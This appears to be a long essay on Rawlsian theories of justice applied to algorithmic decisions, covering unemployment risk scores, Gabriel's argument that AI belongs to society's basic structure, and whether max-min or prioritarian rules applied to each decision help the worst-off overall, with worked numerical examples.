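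A feature of AMAS shows why it is attractive to separate the prediction from the decision rule. Its variable for care duties lowered the predicted chance of work for women but not for men with the same duties. Defenders said that this reflected the "harsh reality" of who does the caring. In the Swiss simulation, accurate scores combined with a rule that favoured people at high risk did more for women than adjusted scores did, which supports correcting for such a reality in the decision rule and not in the prediction. If the rule had instead withheld help from people at high risk, women would have received fewer places under the same accurate scores, and Kuppler and colleagues would blame the rule for that.

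Kuppler and colleagues' standard for predictions is harder to defend. They call an algorithm "error-fair" if its errors are statistically independent of everything about the person, observed or not. But suppose one jobseeker has a 90% risk of staying unemployed, another has a 50% risk, and the model gets both risks exactly right. If the error is the gap between the predicted risk and what happens, the first jobseeker's error is 10 points nine times out of ten and 90 points otherwise, while the second's is always 50 points. The errors depend on who the person is, so the model is not error-fair. Kuppler and colleagues admit that error fairness may be impossible to achieve and treat it as an aspiration, but this model falls short of it even though its risk estimates cannot be improved.

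They suggest measuring the problem by how well a linear regression can predict the errors from people's features. This test gives a more sensible result for the two jobseekers, since each one's overestimates and underestimates average to zero. For the same reason, the test can fail to detect when a model is far less precise for one group than for another. It also counts all errors alike, although an error only changes a decision if it moves someone across the cutoff for a place.

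An employment service has to choose a principle before it can know what to predict. To allocate help by need, it has to predict each person's risk of staying out of work. For efficiency it has to predict how much each person would gain from help, and for prioritarianism it has to predict both. Kuppler and colleagues' procedure therefore starts with the choice of principle. An employment office that buys a ready-made risk score before choosing a principle can't apply efficiency or prioritarianism without further data.

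Zezulka and Genin argue that it often makes no sense to call a predictor fair apart from the policy that uses it. Their best reason is that the policy changes the outcomes being predicted. If the service sends everyone with a high risk score on a good course, some of them find work, and predictions that were accurate under the old policy become false alarms. They cite a proof by Mishler and Dalmasso that a score with equal error rates across groups at training will no longer have them once people act on it. In the Swiss data, risk scores overestimated how many people would stay unemployed if each person got the programme that suited them best.

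A service can restore much of the division by predicting each person's outcome under every available programme, including none, as Zezulka and Genin did. Changing the assignment rule doesn't make those predictions wrong, provided the programmes work as well as before. The service can then use the same predictions to compare max-min, prioritarian and utilitarian rules.

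## The claim that AI belongs to society's basic structure

An employment service with good predictions can choose between max-min, prioritarian and utilitarian rules, but so far nothing obliges it to choose Rawls's max-min rule. It would be obliged to if its software belonged to the basic structure, the system of major institutions that Rawls's two principles govern. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) argues that some AI systems now do. This philosophical essay proposes no training objective, but if it is right, the people who build and run these systems owe the public much more than equal error rates.

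### From technology to the basic structure

Gabriel counts three mentions of technology in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, where the parties behind the veil of ignorance don't know how advanced their society's technology is. On one prominent reading, Marx treated technology as a force that drives history and shapes people's moral beliefs, which leaves little room to judge it morally. Gabriel thinks both views neglect how people shape technology through just or unjust choices about what to design, develop and adopt.

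The argument has three steps. First, the basic structure consists of sociotechnical systems, in which people and technology together produce stable practices. Second, AI now shapes some of these systems. Third, those systems meet both of Rawls's conditions for applying principles of justice to a practice.

The first step counts software as part of an institution, along with its laws and officials. In a welfare office, for example, a program that picks which claims officials check twice changes how the office treats people, even if no law changes. For the second step, Gabriel points to bail and parole, policing, welfare, public housing, loans, insurance and job advertising. He quotes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who contrasts credit scoring with engineering. An engineer can study a bridge without changing it, but a lender who labels a borrower risky and charges a higher rate makes that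 borrower more likely to default.

One of Rawls's two conditions is that society needs the practice to maintain "background justice". A long series of fair deals can still leave some people so poor that they have to accept whatever terms the rich offer. A just society therefore needs institutions that keep correcting the distribution. Gabriel argues that algorithms now play a part in maintaining background justice, because they turn a person's past choices into future opportunities. Suppose someone misses rent payments during an illness. A landlord, an insurer and a bank may all use programs that pick up the missed payments. Each response may be reasonable, but together they can keep that person from recovering financially.

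The other condition is a profound effect on people's chances in life. Gabriel thinks many systems meet it, since they help decide who loses food assistance, how much health care a person gets and whom the police stop.

Profound effects alone can't make something part of the basic structure. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, religion has such effects but falls outside it. Gabriel grants that search engines and recommendation systems probably have them too, but is unsure whether these systems matter for background justice. His argument is strongest for programs used inside courts and welfare offices, which already assign rights and divide advantages. It is weaker for a single bank's model, because a refused applicant can try another bank. It becomes stronger if all the banks buy the same score.

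### What Rawls's principles would demand

Rawls wanted citizens to be able to know and accept the grounds on which their institutions work. Gabriel concludes from this publicity condition that an organisation can't justify a system in the basic structure by private goals such as profit, and must give reasons that people with different values could accept. Its developers must test the system before using it and explain its performance in nontechnical language. Secret scores for hiring or credit are hard to reconcile with these requirements.

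The basic liberties include equal treatment under the law. An official who applies the rules unevenly because of racial bias violates this liberty, and Gabriel sees no reason to excuse the same bias in a program. Rawls thought the full list of liberties depends partly on a society's technology. Gabriel suggests that the list may now have to include a right to privacy, with protection against invasive surveillance and manipulation.

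Removing race from a model's inputs does not achieve fair equality of opportunity if race has already affected people's schooling and work records. Gabriel therefore favours systems that counteract such effects. He admits that this may conflict with treating individuals consistently, a requirement he derives from the basic liberties. If that derivation is right, consistency takes priority under Rawls's strict ranking of liberty over opportunity, and corrective measures could not treat individuals inconsistently.

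Gabriel sets a minimum standard and a higher standard for how AI systems affect the worst-off. A system fails the minimum if it makes the most disadvantaged people worse off in absolute terms, however efficient it is. It meets the higher standard only if it makes them as well off as they could be under any alternative design. Suppose the worst-off group has 20 units of primary goods under the current process for handling benefit claims. Program A would lower this to 19, program B would raise it to 23, and program C, which sends every refusal to a caseworker, would raise it to 26. A fails the minimum standard, B meets only the minimum, and C meets both.

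The result depends on which alternatives are compared. A company selling risk scores will naturally compare one model with another, but a public office could also spend the money on more caseworkers or use a simple rule like the German decision tree, which would better satisfy the publicity requirement. A serious comparison must include options like these, and Gabriel does not say who should choose them.

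Gabriel also denies that a society can simply let companies build what they like and compensate the losers through taxes. Rawls counts the social conditions for self-respect among the primary goods, and while money can replace lost income, it can't easily restore the self-respect of someone whom an agency has repeatedly treated as a suspect.

Gabriel refers sometimes to the least advantaged member of society and sometimes to the least advantaged member of "that system". The difference matters in practice because the worst-off applicant assessed by a program that selects senior managers may be quite rich. The wording about society is closer to Rawls, but applying it requires knowing how one system affects people's lives as a whole, and improving each system separately may not help the worst-off overall.

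### An institution, part of one, or a tool

Gabriel claims that AI forms part of institutions. In the book *Algorithmic Institutionalism*, Ricardo Fabrino Mendonça, Fernando Filgueiras and Virgílio Almeida make the stronger claim that algorithms are themselves institutions. In a talk on the book, Almeida (2024) uses political science's definition of an institution as a fairly lasting collection of rules and organised practices that survives changes in the people involved. On the dating app Bumble, only women can start a conversation, while on Tinder either person can. Each app's rule shapes how millions of strangers approach one another, much as a custom would.

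Almeida wants to avoid treating algorithms either as beings with a life of their own or as neutral instruments. One of his examples is a score that ranks patients for life-saving treatment. Even a seemingly technical choice, the number of decimal places, can affect who lives, because with fewer decimals more patients tie and some other rule has to decide between them. Almeida thinks technical experts shouldn't settle such matters alone.

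This concept of an institution is looser than Rawls's, which requires that everyone involved know the rules. Bumble's rule meets that requirement, but a trained model with millions of parameters does not, because even its operator may be unable to state the rules it follows. Being an institution also isn't enough to place something in the basic structure, since Rawls counted games and rituals as institutions too. Gabriel therefore doesn't need the stronger claim, which wouldn't establish his conclusion anyway.

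Some philosophers who see algorithms as parts of institutions describe certain cases of algorithmic bias as institutional bias. A program can be unobjectionable on its own and still produce biased results because of the institution around it. For example, an accurate score of unemployment risk produces biased results if an employment office uses it to withhold help from the people at highest risk. Sometimes no repair to the program will help because the institution is at fault, but in other cases changing the program is a way to change the institution. Narayanan (2025) similarly argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the debate over whether algorithms can be fair is misguided, because it is unclear how, if at all, their statistical properties relate to what happens to people.

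The third view is that an algorithm is only a tool, like a thermometer, and that the judge or doctor who uses it makes the decision. The three views differ on who is accountable for a wrongful outcome.

| View of the algorithm | Who answers for the outcome | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| It is an institution | Those who develop and run it, to the public | The office that adopted it can blame the developers |
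| It is part of an institution | The court, agency or company that runs the practice, while developers owe tests and explanations | Several bodies share the duty and can blame one another |
| It is a tool | The person who uses it | That person may be unable to check or overrule it |

The tool view works only if the user really decides, and the Austrian courts had to establish whether advisers did so when they used the AMS program. When several bodies share responsibility, it helps to locate the fault more precisely. Lee-Stronach, in *Liberalism and Automated Injustice*, distinguishes the choice of subject and objective, the choice of data and algorithm, and the code and equipment that carry out those choices. Suppose a welfare department automatically sends debt notices to people it thinks it has overpaid. If the only objective is to miss as few overpayments as possible, the program could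 achieve it by sending everyone a notice. Better data or code wouldn't fix that, because the fault lies with whoever set an objective that gives no weight to mistaken demands for money.

Westerstrand (2025), in *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems*, builds on Gabriel to argue that companies that provide influential technology are part of the basic structure and should follow Rawlsian principles directly. Others reply that the basic structure includes only institutions with legal power to coerce, and that the state should regulate companies from outside, which would respect the freedom of association Rawls valued. Westerstrand answers that regulation alone has not been enough and that these companies now affect people's opportunities as deeply as public bodies do.

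Gabriel thinks justice restricts what companies may do even if they fall outside the basic structure. Rawls kept the media outside it, for instance, but still wanted their organisation to protect the fair value of political liberties. Gabriel infers that developers have at least a duty not to undermine just institutions. Whether a company belongs to the basic structure therefore determines whether it has to aim at the good of the worst-off or only avoid undermining the institutions that do.

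### Principles for society and decisions in one office

In *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, Michelson (2023) objects that principles for a whole society give little guidance on particular decisions. A court cannot work out how to score defendants from a principle that protects free speech. Like Kuppler and colleagues, Michelson turns to Elster's idea of local justice, which holds that hospitals, employers and parole boards may each need different principles. He proposes that researchers first identify the area of social life, then list the harms that can occur there, and then choose a metric for one of those harms. For example, bail scores and predictions of medical need may both disadvantage Black Americans through flawed data, but bail raises questions of equal treatment by the law and medical predictions raise questions of access to care.

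A Rawlsian can reply that the principles reach local decisions through several stages. People choose the principles behind the veil of ignorance, use them to design a constitution, and then make laws under that constitution. Judges and officials apply those laws to particular cases with full knowledge of the facts. A legislature committed to fair opportunity might pass a law on hiring software, and an employer would follow that law without having to apply Rawls's principles itself. This reply works for most of what Gabriel says, but it does not fully defend his demand that a system make the worst-off as well off as any alternative design would, because that demand applies the difference principle directly to a design decision.

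Michelson's main example is more favourable to Gabriel than Michelson suggests. It concerns pricing programs that might learn to keep prices above the competitive level without their owners ever agreeing to do so. Economists studying this in simulations measure the extra profit with the index

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

If sellers would earn 10 under competition and 20 as a monopoly, and actually earn 17, the index is 0.7. Michelson points out that metrics comparing protected groups can't detect the harm from this overpricing, because every buyer pays too much. The harm comes from the combined effect of many private transactions, and it is heaviest for poor people who buy essentials. Rawls wanted the basic structure to correct effects of this kind. Max-min can also detect the harm without comparing groups, since higher prices lower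 the absolute position of the poorest.

### When the worst outcome should decide

Rawls thought it rational to use max-min, which means choosing by the worst outcome, only when probabilities are unknown, there is little need for further gains, and some outcomes are unacceptable. Critics of Rawlsian approaches to algorithmic fairness also object that most design decisions meet at most one of these three conditions. Companies make such decisions repeatedly and can often reverse them. A music service that takes no risks will recommend only what its listeners already know, and a max-min program for betting on horses would always advise against placing a bet. Laws and international agreements on AI come closer to Rawls's case because they involve unknown probabilities and grave dangers, but their possible gains are also large.

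Gabriel, however, is concerned with systems that can leave someone in jail or without food assistance, not with betting programs or music services. Such a loss may be unacceptable in the sense Rawls intended. An applicant may also apply for only one mortgage in a lifetime, and so can't count on gains and losses averaging out as a bank that makes 10,000 loans can. The difference principle may also have support that does not depend on choosing by the worst outcome, such as the requirement that everyone be able to accept it.

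The critics also ask whose interests count. In their COMPAS experiment, Heidari and colleagues assigned benefits only to defendants, but victims, taxpayers and people who never encounter the police also have an interest in bail decisions. Gabriel avoids this problem by starting from society as a whole. Anyone who treats a single program as a small society with its own worst-off members still faces it.

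The critics use insurance to show how hard it can be to define those members. Suppose a mutual insurer, which its customers own, has 1,000 members. In one year, 100 of them each lose €1,000, and 20 others claim for losses they did not have. The insurer's program refuses 5 valid claims and pays 5 invalid ones. The insurer pays 100 claims in all, so each member's premium is €100.

| Members | Number | Result without insurance | Result with insurance |
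|---|---|---|---|
| No loss and no claim | 880 | €0 | −€100 |
| Valid claim, paid | 95 | −€1,000 | −€100 |
| Valid claim, refused | 5 | −€1,000 | −€1,100 |
| Invalid claim, refused | 15 | €0 | −€100 |
| Invalid claim, paid | 5 | €0 | +€900 |

If the worst-off are the people with the worst final result, max-min rules out the insurance scheme because the lowest result is −€1,100 with insurance and −€1,000 without it. This holds even though insurance reduces the number of people with a large loss from 100 to 5. The same reasoning implied that the bank in an earlier section should stop lending.

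One solution is to leave wrongly decided claims out when defining the groups, as Rawls sets aside extreme cases. Everyone else with a claim then ends up at −€100, which makes the scheme look attractive but ignores the people whom research on algorithmic errors is supposed to protect. A better solution is to compare what people in each position can expect before the year begins, as Rawls does with lifetime prospects. Without insurance, each member has a 10% chance of losing €1,000. The scheme cuts the chance of a large loss to 0.5% and keeps the average loss at €100, so cautious members would all prefer it.

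That answer assumes that the errors could happen to anyone. Suppose instead that 50 members have no formal paperwork for their belongings, and that all 5 wrongful refusals fall on them. Their average loss is €100 without insurance but €200 with it, because they pay the premium and never receive a payout. They now occupy a recognisable position that the scheme makes worse, so a Rawlsian has good reason to demand a different claims process for them. Whether an error makes someone "worst-off" therefore depends partly on whether it repeatedly affects the same kind of person.

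A final difficulty is that people behind Rawls's veil know no probabilities, so they could not distinguish an insurer that wrongly refuses a hundred claims for each one it wrongly pays from an insurer that does the reverse. The stages between principle and case solve this problem, because people can choose the principle without the statistics and then use the statistics to apply it. An engineer who accepts Rawls therefore does not have to ignore the test data.

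### An ideal in an unjust society

Rawls worked out his principles for a society in which nearly everyone does what justice requires. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, argue that such ideals can mislead people in an unjust society. They see the usual fairness metrics as small ideals of this kind, because a researcher who uses one imagines a fair world, measures how far the data depart from it, and changes the model to narrow the gap. The researcher may never find out what caused the gap or who is responsible for it.

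Their example is a university that wants to admit men and women to graduate computer science at equal rates but forbids its model to use gender. The model can do this by favouring research areas that women more often choose, such as human-computer interaction. This helps women in that area but hurts women applying in machine learning, where the department has the fewest women, because their applications resemble men's. Admission rates move closer to the ideal, but the policy discourages women from entering the areas where they are rare.

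Fazelpour and Lipton also describe a judge who refuses parole to everybody. This achieves perfect parity between groups, but each prisoner can still complain of being denied a proper hearing. Gabriel's standard handles this case better than the metrics they criticise. Refusing everyone leaves the worst-off prisoners worse off than they need to be, so it fails when compared with other ways of deciding. That comparison requires a list of feasible options but no account of a perfectly just world. However, Rawls ranks the difference principle below equal liberty and fair opportunity, and a designer who applies it while those are missing may reduce the effects of an injustice without addressing its cause.

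Fazelpour and Lipton want to keep ideals. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, they treat them as hypotheses about what would solve an actual problem, which people should revise if the solution fails. Max-min can be treated as such a hypothesis. The Swiss simulations, for instance, estimated how different rules would change women's long-term unemployment. An office that adopted such a rule and found no improvement would have reason to reconsider it.

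Silva (2025), in *Justice and AI Fairness*, argues that Rawls leaves out structural power, the advantage that some groups have over others through everyday habits and unwritten rules. Silva adapts a school exercise in which a teacher told blue-eyed pupils that they were superior, and imagines a bright brown-eyed girl whom the teacher gradually stops noticing when she raises her hand. Amazon's experimental recruiting program, trained mostly on men's CVs, similarly rated women applicants lower. Silva adds that Rawls defines the worst-off by income, not by gender or race, and that his theory even permits leaving a particular injustice in place if this helps society become just in the long run.

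The reply is that Rawls's other principles address discrimination more directly than the difference principle does. Applying the rules with bias violates equal liberty, and giving equally able women worse prospects than men violates fair opportunity. Rawls also accepted that sex or race can define a relevant social position when a society bases unequal rights on it. But he offers no method for discovering bias that nobody has noticed. Silva recommends a method from the philosopher Iris Marion Young, in which people in disadvantaged groups meet to compare their experiences, as women did before "sexual harassment" had a name. Prisoners who each thought they had been unlucky with parole might discover a pattern. An audit could then check whether the pattern was real, and Gabriel's principles would help decide what should replace the faulty system.

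### Procedures and free persons

A just distribution of outcomes may not be enough if an unjust procedure produces it. In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) say that most critics of algorithms look for unjust outcomes and assume that the procedure treats like cases alike. They dispute that assumption with a mortgage example. One applicant is a single mother whose career has gaps because she could not find affordable childcare. A couple lives in a neighbourhood that lenders historically refused to serve, with underfunded schools and few public amenities. A third applicant has the same credit risk but none of these disadvantages. A lender that uses only predicted risk treats them all alike, although injustice explains the risk in the first two cases but not the third.

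The predictions can be entirely accurate, because unjust conditions affect both the information on the application form, such as the postcode, and the applicant's real chance of repaying. The postcode therefore predicts default as long as those conditions persist. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach conclude that a human must consider whether the cases are really alike before acting on the score. They call deciding how to treat someone purely from an algorithm's output "doxastic negligence" (carelessness in forming beliefs). The lender should also consider options beyond yes and no, such as a different rate or help from social services.

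Gabriel could accept much of this argument, since publicity and fair opportunity concern more than final outcomes. But it would be hard to put into practice. A bank may have no good way to learn why someone's risk is high, and many applicants would resent the questions. Loan officers with more discretion may also treat similar applicants differently, which is one reason lenders adopted fixed rules. And a loan that the single mother can't repay will not compensate her for the lack of childcare. The argument is strongest for public bodies, which can change both the decision and the conditions that made a person a bad risk.

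Schultz (2026), in *Can Algorithms Really Treat Us Fairly?*, doubts that any prediction can satisfy Rawls. Rawls's citizens regard one another as free, meaning able to form and revise their own aims and to make claims that others have to take seriously. An algorithm has no mind, so it cannot regard anyone as free. Schultz argues that a court treats a defendant as a predictable object if it refuses bail because a program gives a 75% chance that the defendant will flee. A human who merely repeats the score does not change this, but a judge with independent reasons might, if those reasons treat the defendant as a free person.

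If lacking a mind disqualified a risk score, it would also disqualify statutes and tax schedules, yet Rawls thought that a just society would govern free people by such rules. Judges also predicted which defendants would flee long before they had software. But a defendant should still be able to answer the prediction, for example by pointing out a new job or a relative who will provide a home. A court can allow this while using a score, but only if the judge is willing to depart from the score.

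### Who sets the objective

Even a public, carefully supervised system pursues an objective that somebody chose. In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) argue that common definitions of fairness take the owner's objective for granted. They distinguish "merit", the quality the decision maker cares about, such as a worker's productivity, from the outcome the affected person cares about, such as income. Under these common definitions, fairness means treating people of equal merit equally, whatever causes differences in merit between people.

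Suppose an employer can tell exactly who would do a job well. Two groups have 100 applicants each, and 60 in the first group and 20 in the second would do well. The employer hires only those 80 people. This policy satisfies predictive parity, which requires hired workers from both groups to succeed equally often, because everyone hired succeeds. Now suppose the employer also hires and trains 20 people from the second group who would do badly at first. Only half of the workers hired from that group succeed initially, so the policy violates predictive parity, although it narrows the income gap between the groups.

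Kasy and Abebe suggest measuring whose interests an algorithm serves by finding the welfare weights that would make its decisions the best ones, given what each person stood to gain. Hu and Chen did much the same for classifiers. If the weights implied by a lender's decisions rise with income, its objective is not prioritarian, even if the lender publicly claims that it is. Kasy and Abebe see such weights as one way to describe power, because the weights reflect the priorities of whoever controls the data and the algorithm.

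Gabriel's publicity condition limits this power by requiring a justification that goes beyond private interest. But a company could publish an excellent justification and still be the only party that can change the objective. Westerstrand's proposal has the same problem, since a company given duties of justice would still be in charge of carrying them out. Almeida thinks algorithmic systems lack both authorisation, by which the public grants power in advance, and accountability, by which the public can make those who use that power answer for it afterwards. He wants democratic oversight to provide both.

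Rawls's theory can accommodate this complaint whether or not an algorithm is an institution. He explicitly includes the legally recognised forms of property in the basic structure. Laws on who may own data, keep a model secret or sell a score to every bank in the country are rules of property, so his principles apply to them even if no single program belongs to the basic structure. A legislature could change those laws without choosing anyone's training objective, for instance by giving applicants' representatives a vote on the objective of a shared credit score.

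## Why max-min in each decision may not help the worst-off overall

Even under better data laws, many separate lenders, employers and public offices would still choose their own decision rules. Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, argues that the worst-off people in society may not end up as well off as possible even if each of these institutions adopts max-min, because several decisions can each satisfy the difference principle while their combined result does not. Most of the methods in the earlier sections apply max-min to one model at a time, so the argument affects nearly all of them if they are meant to achieve justice in Rawls's sense.

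Principles other than Rawls's face the same problem. Paseau and Saunders (2015) point out in *Fairness and Aggregation* that two unfair distributions can cancel out, and that two distributions can each be fair in isolation but unfair in total. Suppose Ana splits 10 units equally with Ben, and later splits another 10 equally with Carl. Ana ends up with 10 units, while Ben and Carl have 5 each. Equal splits are certain to add up to equal totals only if the same people take part in all of them.

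### Two rounds of scholarships

*Towards Just AI Systems*, a 2025 forum post that builds on Franke's paper, illustrates the problem with two students, Dana and Eli. In each of two independent rounds, a committee chooses whether to give them unequal or equal stipends.

| | Unequal award (Dana, Eli) | Equal award (Dana, Eli) |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Round 2 | 6, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Total | 8, 7 | 4, 4 |

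According to the post, the difference principle favours the equal award in both rounds, because Eli's three extra units in round 1 don't benefit Dana and Dana's four extra units in round 2 don't benefit Eli. But if the committee chooses the unequal award in both rounds, the student with the lower total has 7 units instead of 4.

This example depends on a strict reading of the difference principle, which allows an inequality only if it makes the worst-off better off. Some engineers read it that way. *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a paper on training one model across many separate holders of data, describes the principle as permitting only differences that help the least advantaged. Parfit thought Rawls's real view was the opposite, that an unequal option is better when it helps some people and hurts nobody.

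Plain max-min has no preference in either round, because the lowest award is always 2. A program that maximises only the lowest award could therefore return any combination, with totals of (4, 4), (4, 7), (8, 4) or (8, 7). Leximin breaks each tie by comparing the other student's award, so it chooses the unequal award both times. The post's example is therefore an objection to plain max-min and a reason to break ties properly, but not an objection to leximin.

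A small change to the numbers produces a case that defeats all three.

| | Unequal award (Dana, Eli) | Equal award (Dana, Eli) |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1, 10 | 2, 2 |
| Round 2 | 10, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Total | 11, 11 | 4, 4 |

Now the equal award has the higher minimum in each round, so max-min and leximin both choose it, and the students finish with 4 units each. The rejected awards would have given them 11 each. Because both students end up with less, giving priority to the worst-off cannot justify the result, however strong that priority is.

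### Two offices that can't coordinate

Telling each decision maker to maximize the lowest total instead of the lowest award may not be enough. Suppose two offices each run one round, and both want the student with the lower total to have as much as possible. The table gives that student's total for each pair of choices.

| | Office 2 awards (10, 1) | Office 2 awards (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Office 1 awards (1, 10) | 11 | 3 |
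| Office 1 awards (2, 2) | 3 | 4 |

If office 1 expects office 2 to give equal awards, it should give equal awards too, because 4 is more than 3. The same reasoning applies to office 2. Each office is then doing the best it can given the other's choice, but the result stays at 4. To reach 11, both offices must switch together, because if only one did, one of the students would end up with 3.

*Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) makes a common argument that Rawls's principles should also apply to companies, because companies are part of society and affect it so strongly that a society can't follow the principles if only its government does. The premise seems right, but a company can share the concern for the worst-off without applying max-min to its own decisions. In this example, a company that knew about the other round would do more for the worst-off by choosing the option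 with the lower minimum.

### Good and bad luck over ten decisions

A defender of max-min in each decision can say that such examples are contrived, and that in practice the combined results will usually be good. The forum post includes two lotteries in response to this objection, each describing what a person may get from an algorithm's decision.

| | 20% chance | 60% chance | 20% chance | Average | Total of ten draws, one standard deviation below average | Total of ten draws, two standard deviations below average |
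|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.4 | 19.7 | 15.4 |
| L2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.0 | 18.0 | 16.0 |

The worst outcome is 1 in both L1 and L2, so the post takes max-min to favor L2, which is more equal. It then supposes that each person gets ten independent draws. The average total grows in proportion to the number of draws, but the standard deviation, a measure of how widely totals vary, grows only with the square root of that number. The post treats a person one standard deviation below average as the worst-off. That person gets 19.7 under L1 and 18.0 under L2, so the post concludes that repetition reverses the single-draw choice of L2.

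The post is right about which lottery is better, but its argument is faulty. On a bell curve, about 16% of people are more than one standard deviation below average, so someone at that cutoff is some way from the bottom. At two standard deviations below average, the lotteries' order reverses, to 15.4 against 16.0. The post justifies its cutoff by saying that Rawls considers only people "within the normal range", but Rawls used that phrase mainly to postpone questions about health care and mental capacity, and he gave no statistical cutoff.

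The flip is also misleading because L1 is never worse than L2. The two lotteries have the same results except that L1 pays 5 where L2 pays 3. A person at any given percentile of the totals therefore has at least as much under L1 as under L2, however many draws there are. The standard deviation can make L1 look worse because good luck raises it as much as bad luck does. The post later argues that real systems tend to make correlated decisions. With a correlation above about 0.23 between draws, the post's measure would rank L2 higher even at one standard deviation.

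Repeating the draw does not reverse a preference under max-min or leximin here either, because max-min is indifferent in a single draw and leximin prefers L1 from the start. The supposed reversal again depends on the strict reading.

Suppose each of ten decisions is a choice between giving everyone 2 and giving half the people 1 and the other half 10. Max-min and leximin both choose the equal option each time, so everyone ends up with 20. Choosing the unequal option each time, with the halves drawn independently at random, would give an average total of 55. On average, 11 people in every 1,024 would still end up below 20, ten of them with 19 and one, who got 1 every time, with 10.

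Whether the worst-off do better therefore depends on who counts as worst-off. Max-min applied to individuals still selects the equal option, because in a city of a million people about a thousand would lose all ten times. But as Tungodden and Vallentyne stress, Rawls gave priority to the combined benefits of a least advantaged group that includes more than the very worst-off individuals. If that group is the worst-off 5%, its average is about 26 under the unequal option, well above the 20 under the equal option. Max-min in each decision is then a poor way to help a group of that size when luck is independent across decisions.

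### When the same people lose every time

In all these cases, gains in some decisions offset losses in others. But if Dana gets the 1 in both rounds, the unequal awards add up to (2, 20) and the equal ones to (4, 4). The worst-off student does better under the equal awards, so choosing by the lowest award in each round gives the right answer.

The general relation is simple. Write bᵢₜ for what person i gets from decision t, and suppose there are T decisions. Then

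lowest total ≥ (lowest bᵢ₁) + (lowest bᵢ₂) + … + (lowest bᵢₜ at t = T).

Everyone gets at least the lowest award in each decision, so nobody's total can fall below the sum of the lowest awards. Applying max-min to each decision makes that sum as large as possible. The lowest total equals the sum when one person gets the lowest award in every decision. If that person would get the lowest award whichever options the decision makers chose, applying max-min to each decision also makes the lowest total as large as possible.

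Uncertainty about other decisions is a better reason to apply max-min in each one than the claim that doing so helps the worst-off overall. A designer who has no idea how other decisions will affect the same people may want to prepare for the worst pattern, in which all the losses fall on one person. Choosing the highest minimum each time gives the best guarantee against that pattern. But this uses max-min as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, which Rawls distinguished from the difference principle, and it is a good rule here only if the worst pattern is reasonably likely or very bad.

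In machine learning, it may be quite likely that the same people lose out in many decisions. Suppose ten employers each reject 30% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, all ten reject about 6 applicants in a million. If they buy the same score and use the same threshold, all ten reject 300,000 in a million. Each employer's rejection rate is 30% either way, so an audit of one employer would not reveal the difference. An auditor would have to follow the same applicants across employers and compare the share rejected by all ten with the share expected if the decisions were independent.

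Even a little overlap in who loses can leave the worst-off with less than the equal option would. In the choice between 2 for everyone and an even chance of 1 or 10, suppose that 4% of people get the same result from all ten decisions because every system relies on the same record about them, while everyone else has independent luck. Half of that 4% lose every time. The average total for the worst-off 5% drops from 26 to about 19, slightly below the 20 they would get from the equal option. If 10% of people get identical results, everyone in the worst-off 5% loses all ten times and ends up with only 10.

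According to the forum post, shocks in credit scoring spread to hiring platforms and then to insurance premiums. That is plausible, and Gabriel's missed rent payments would work in much the same way. But the 2015 paper by Dokko, Li and Hayes cited in the post is about credit scores and committed relationships, so it is weak support for a chain from lenders to employers to insurers. Max-min in each decision can protect the worst-off or hold them back, depending on how often real systems reject the same people, which has to be measured for each market.

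Overlap also causes problems for the usual parity metrics, contrary to the post's claim that they add up safely. Suppose two employers each accept half the applicants from group A and half from group B. In group A they accept different halves, so everyone gets one offer. In group B they accept the same half, so half the group gets two offers and the other half gets none. The two groups have the same acceptance rate at each employer and the same average number of offers, but half of group B has no offer, compared with nobody in group A.

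### Whether prioritarian rules add up better

Prioritarian rules have the same defect when they apply to the gains from each decision. In the earlier choice between (1, 10) and (2, 2), the sum of logarithms (an exponent of 0 in the power family) is 2.30 for the unequal award and 1.39 for the equal one, so a prioritarian chooses the unequal award in both rounds and the students get 11 each. With an exponent of −1, the scores are −1.1 and −1, so the prioritarian chooses the equal award and they get 4 each. Engineers often call this family α-fairness, where α is 1 minus the exponent, so the choice switches to the equal award somewhere between α = 1 and α = 2.

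A rule that gives the worst-off weaker priority than max-min has the same problem in other cases. Suppose a committee scores each award by adding the square roots of the two students' amounts. In the first round, (4, 4) scores 4 and (1, 7.5) scores 3.74, so the committee chooses (4, 4). If the second round offers (4, 4) or (7.5, 1), it chooses (4, 4) again, and each student receives a total of 8. The two rejected awards would have given each student 8.5.

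Such a case exists for every strictly concave function w. Take two unequal amounts, x and y. Concavity means that giving both people the average of x and y scores higher than giving one x and the other y. If w is also continuous, giving both a slightly smaller amount m still scores higher. The committee then chooses (m, m) over (x, y) in round 1 and over (y, x) in round 2, so both people end up with 2m, which is less than x + y. Only a plain sum of benefits avoids this, because maximizing it in each independent decision also maximizes the overall total.

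The defect shrinks if prioritarians use people's levels, as Parfit intended, and each decision is small compared with those levels. Suppose Dana and Eli both start at 100, and the choice is between (101, 107.5) and (104, 104). The square roots add up to 20.42 and 20.40, so the prioritarian rule chooses the unequal award, and the students each reach 108.5 after two rounds. Over this small range w is nearly linear, so a prioritarian weighs the two students' gains nearly equally until their levels diverge.

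Max-min doesn't benefit in this way. If the students start at 100 and the choice is between (1, 10) and (2, 2), max-min still chooses the equal award because 102 is more than 101. It does the same in round 2, so they finish at 104 instead of 111. A prioritarian chooses the unequal award here even with an exponent of −3, which gives far more priority to the badly off than any exponent Heidari and colleagues considered.

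So using current levels instead of gains prevents many small mistakes for a prioritarian but does not improve max-min's choices. To avoid the mistake, a follower of max-min would have to use people's expected final levels, including what they will get from later decisions. If the committee knows that round 2 will give Dana 10 and Eli 1, then max-min on final levels selects (1, 10) in round 1. A lender seldom has such a forecast. It can more easily estimate roughly how well off its applicants are now, which is all a prioritarian needs when each decision is small. For large decisions, such as refusing a mortgage or imposing a prison sentence, a prioritarian needs forecasts too.

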